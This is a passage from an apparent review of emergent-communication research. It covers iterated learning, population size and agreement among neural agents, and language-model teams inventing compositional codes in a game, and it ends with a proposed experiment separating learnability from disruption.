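In the third row, the new sender can use different messages from the old sender's, as long as the old receiver reconstructs the same image from them. This gives the new sender more freedom to find a simpler code. The full method adds a reward for varied messages and makes the receiver attempt a reconstruction after every symbol.

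Copying messages, the standard method, made almost no difference. The new senders saw plenty of examples, so the bottleneck limited only what they could learn from each one. Changing the game helped about as much as changing the learners. On Shapes3D, making the receiver reconstruct the image after every symbol was enough to raise topographic similarity to 0.270.

Even the best scores are low. As in Guo's experiments with numbers, this may be because the agents have to extract the attributes from their input before they can name them.

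### Why larger populations often fail to help

Enlarging the community doesn't necessarily replace the pressure that new learners provide. Each agent has more partners to satisfy, and people in larger groups do develop more structured languages, but Rita and colleagues found no benefit from adding neural agents that all learn at the same speed.

The reason seems to be that a neural receiver can easily learn and remember a separate vocabulary for every sender. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* shows this by comparing two setups. In one, five agents only sent messages and five only received them. In the other, all ten did both, and each receiver also learned to imitate the symbols it received. Agreement is the chance that two agents use the same symbol for the same target in the same scene.

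| Objects | Success, separate roles | Agreement, separate roles | Success, both roles | Agreement, both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 97% | 6% | 99% | 93% |
| Everyday photographs with one distractor | 98% | 2% | 100% | 94% |
| Celebrity photographs | 89% | 14% | 97% | 83% |

With separate roles, the receivers learned every sender's private code, even though their networks were fairly small. Such a population has several codes and puts little pressure on any of them. Training the receivers to imitate was not enough to change this, and with celebrity photographs it raised agreement only from 14% to 19%. An agent that both sends and receives has a reason to reuse what it has heard, because it will soon have to make itself understood.

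Population size mattered little even when agents had both roles. Populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents all reached 91% to 92% agreement, and success fell slightly, from 99% to 96%, as the population grew.

Shared codes helped newcomers. In populations of 100 agents that talked about colours, the researchers varied how strongly agents imitated each other and then added a new agent. The newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to learn the population's code when there was no imitation, and fewer than 5,000 when imitation was strongest. But a shared code can still be holistic. These agents used single symbols that tended to stand for bundles of attributes, such as one that went with celebrities who were smiling, young and blond.

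Adding agents is also different from replacing them. If the population is stable, every agent has time to learn every message, however arbitrary, and none has to reconstruct the code from a sample of it.

### Newcomers among language models

Large language models can learn a code from examples in their prompts, so researchers can replace an agent without training a network. Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had such models play a referential game over several generations. According to Talebirad and colleagues, the languages were holistic at first and gained compositional structure as they passed between generations. This fits the results with people but is open to the same objection, because the models have learned from vast amounts of compositional human language.

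*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can create compositional codes without any newcomers. In the game, one agent sees the symptoms of an imaginary alien and another knows the treatments. Every character they send uses up time. The right treatments change from round to round, so the agents can't memorise them. When time was short, the strongest models invented terse codes with reusable parts, which they could combine into new messages.

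The agents did this only if they could discuss the previous rounds and agree on conventions. Unlike the people in the 2008 chains, they designed their code on purpose. Agents that can plan a language may not need generations of learners to shape it, but the neural networks in most referential games cannot plan one.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then replaced one member of the team. The newcomer could see messages and actions from earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the team had defined its terms. It could still learn the language, and so could weaker models that had failed to invent one themselves. Newcomers asked more questions about non-compositional terms. They asked fewer questions overall if they had seen more rounds.

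These questions are direct evidence that arbitrary terms are harder for newcomers. They may also help such terms survive, because a learner that can ask what a word means, unlike a receiver in an ordinary referential game, doesn't have to infer the meaning from a pattern. This weakens the bottleneck that iterated learning relies on.

### Learnability or disruption?

Replacing an agent puts hard-to-learn codes at a disadvantage. It also disrupts a pair that might otherwise have kept its first code. Old messages stop earning reward for a while, so the sender may try others. If only this disruption mattered, any equally large disturbance would work as well as a new learner.

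Several results suggest that learnability matters more than disruption. In *Emergent Communication*, restarting the receiver brought little benefit once each new receiver trained for more than 250 steps, even though the restarts were just as disruptive. In Guo and colleagues' game, agents that received bags of items also went through repeated replacements without developing a compositional code. And in De Ponte and colleagues' experiment with rare features, every new pupil disrupted the language, but it never became fully compositional.

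An experiment with drawings points the same way. As Kirby describes it, people reproduced an abstract drawing, and each result went to the next person. Some could look at the drawing while they copied it, and others had to work from memory. Errors changed the drawings in both groups, but the drawings became simpler only when people had to learn them to reproduce them from memory.

Disruption may still be necessary, since agents can't switch to an easier code if they never leave the old one. Some kinds of disturbance can also favour compositional codes without any new learners, as Kuciński and colleagues showed with noisy channels and partial credit.

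An experiment could separate the effects of learnability and disruption by replacing receivers on a fixed schedule while changing which code they find easiest. Kharitonov and Baroni's receivers learned the sum-and-difference code faster than the compositional one when they had to output sums and differences. If learnability drives the change, a sender that keeps getting new receivers of this kind should move towards the sum-and-difference code. There is no particular reason to expect that shift if disruption drives the change.
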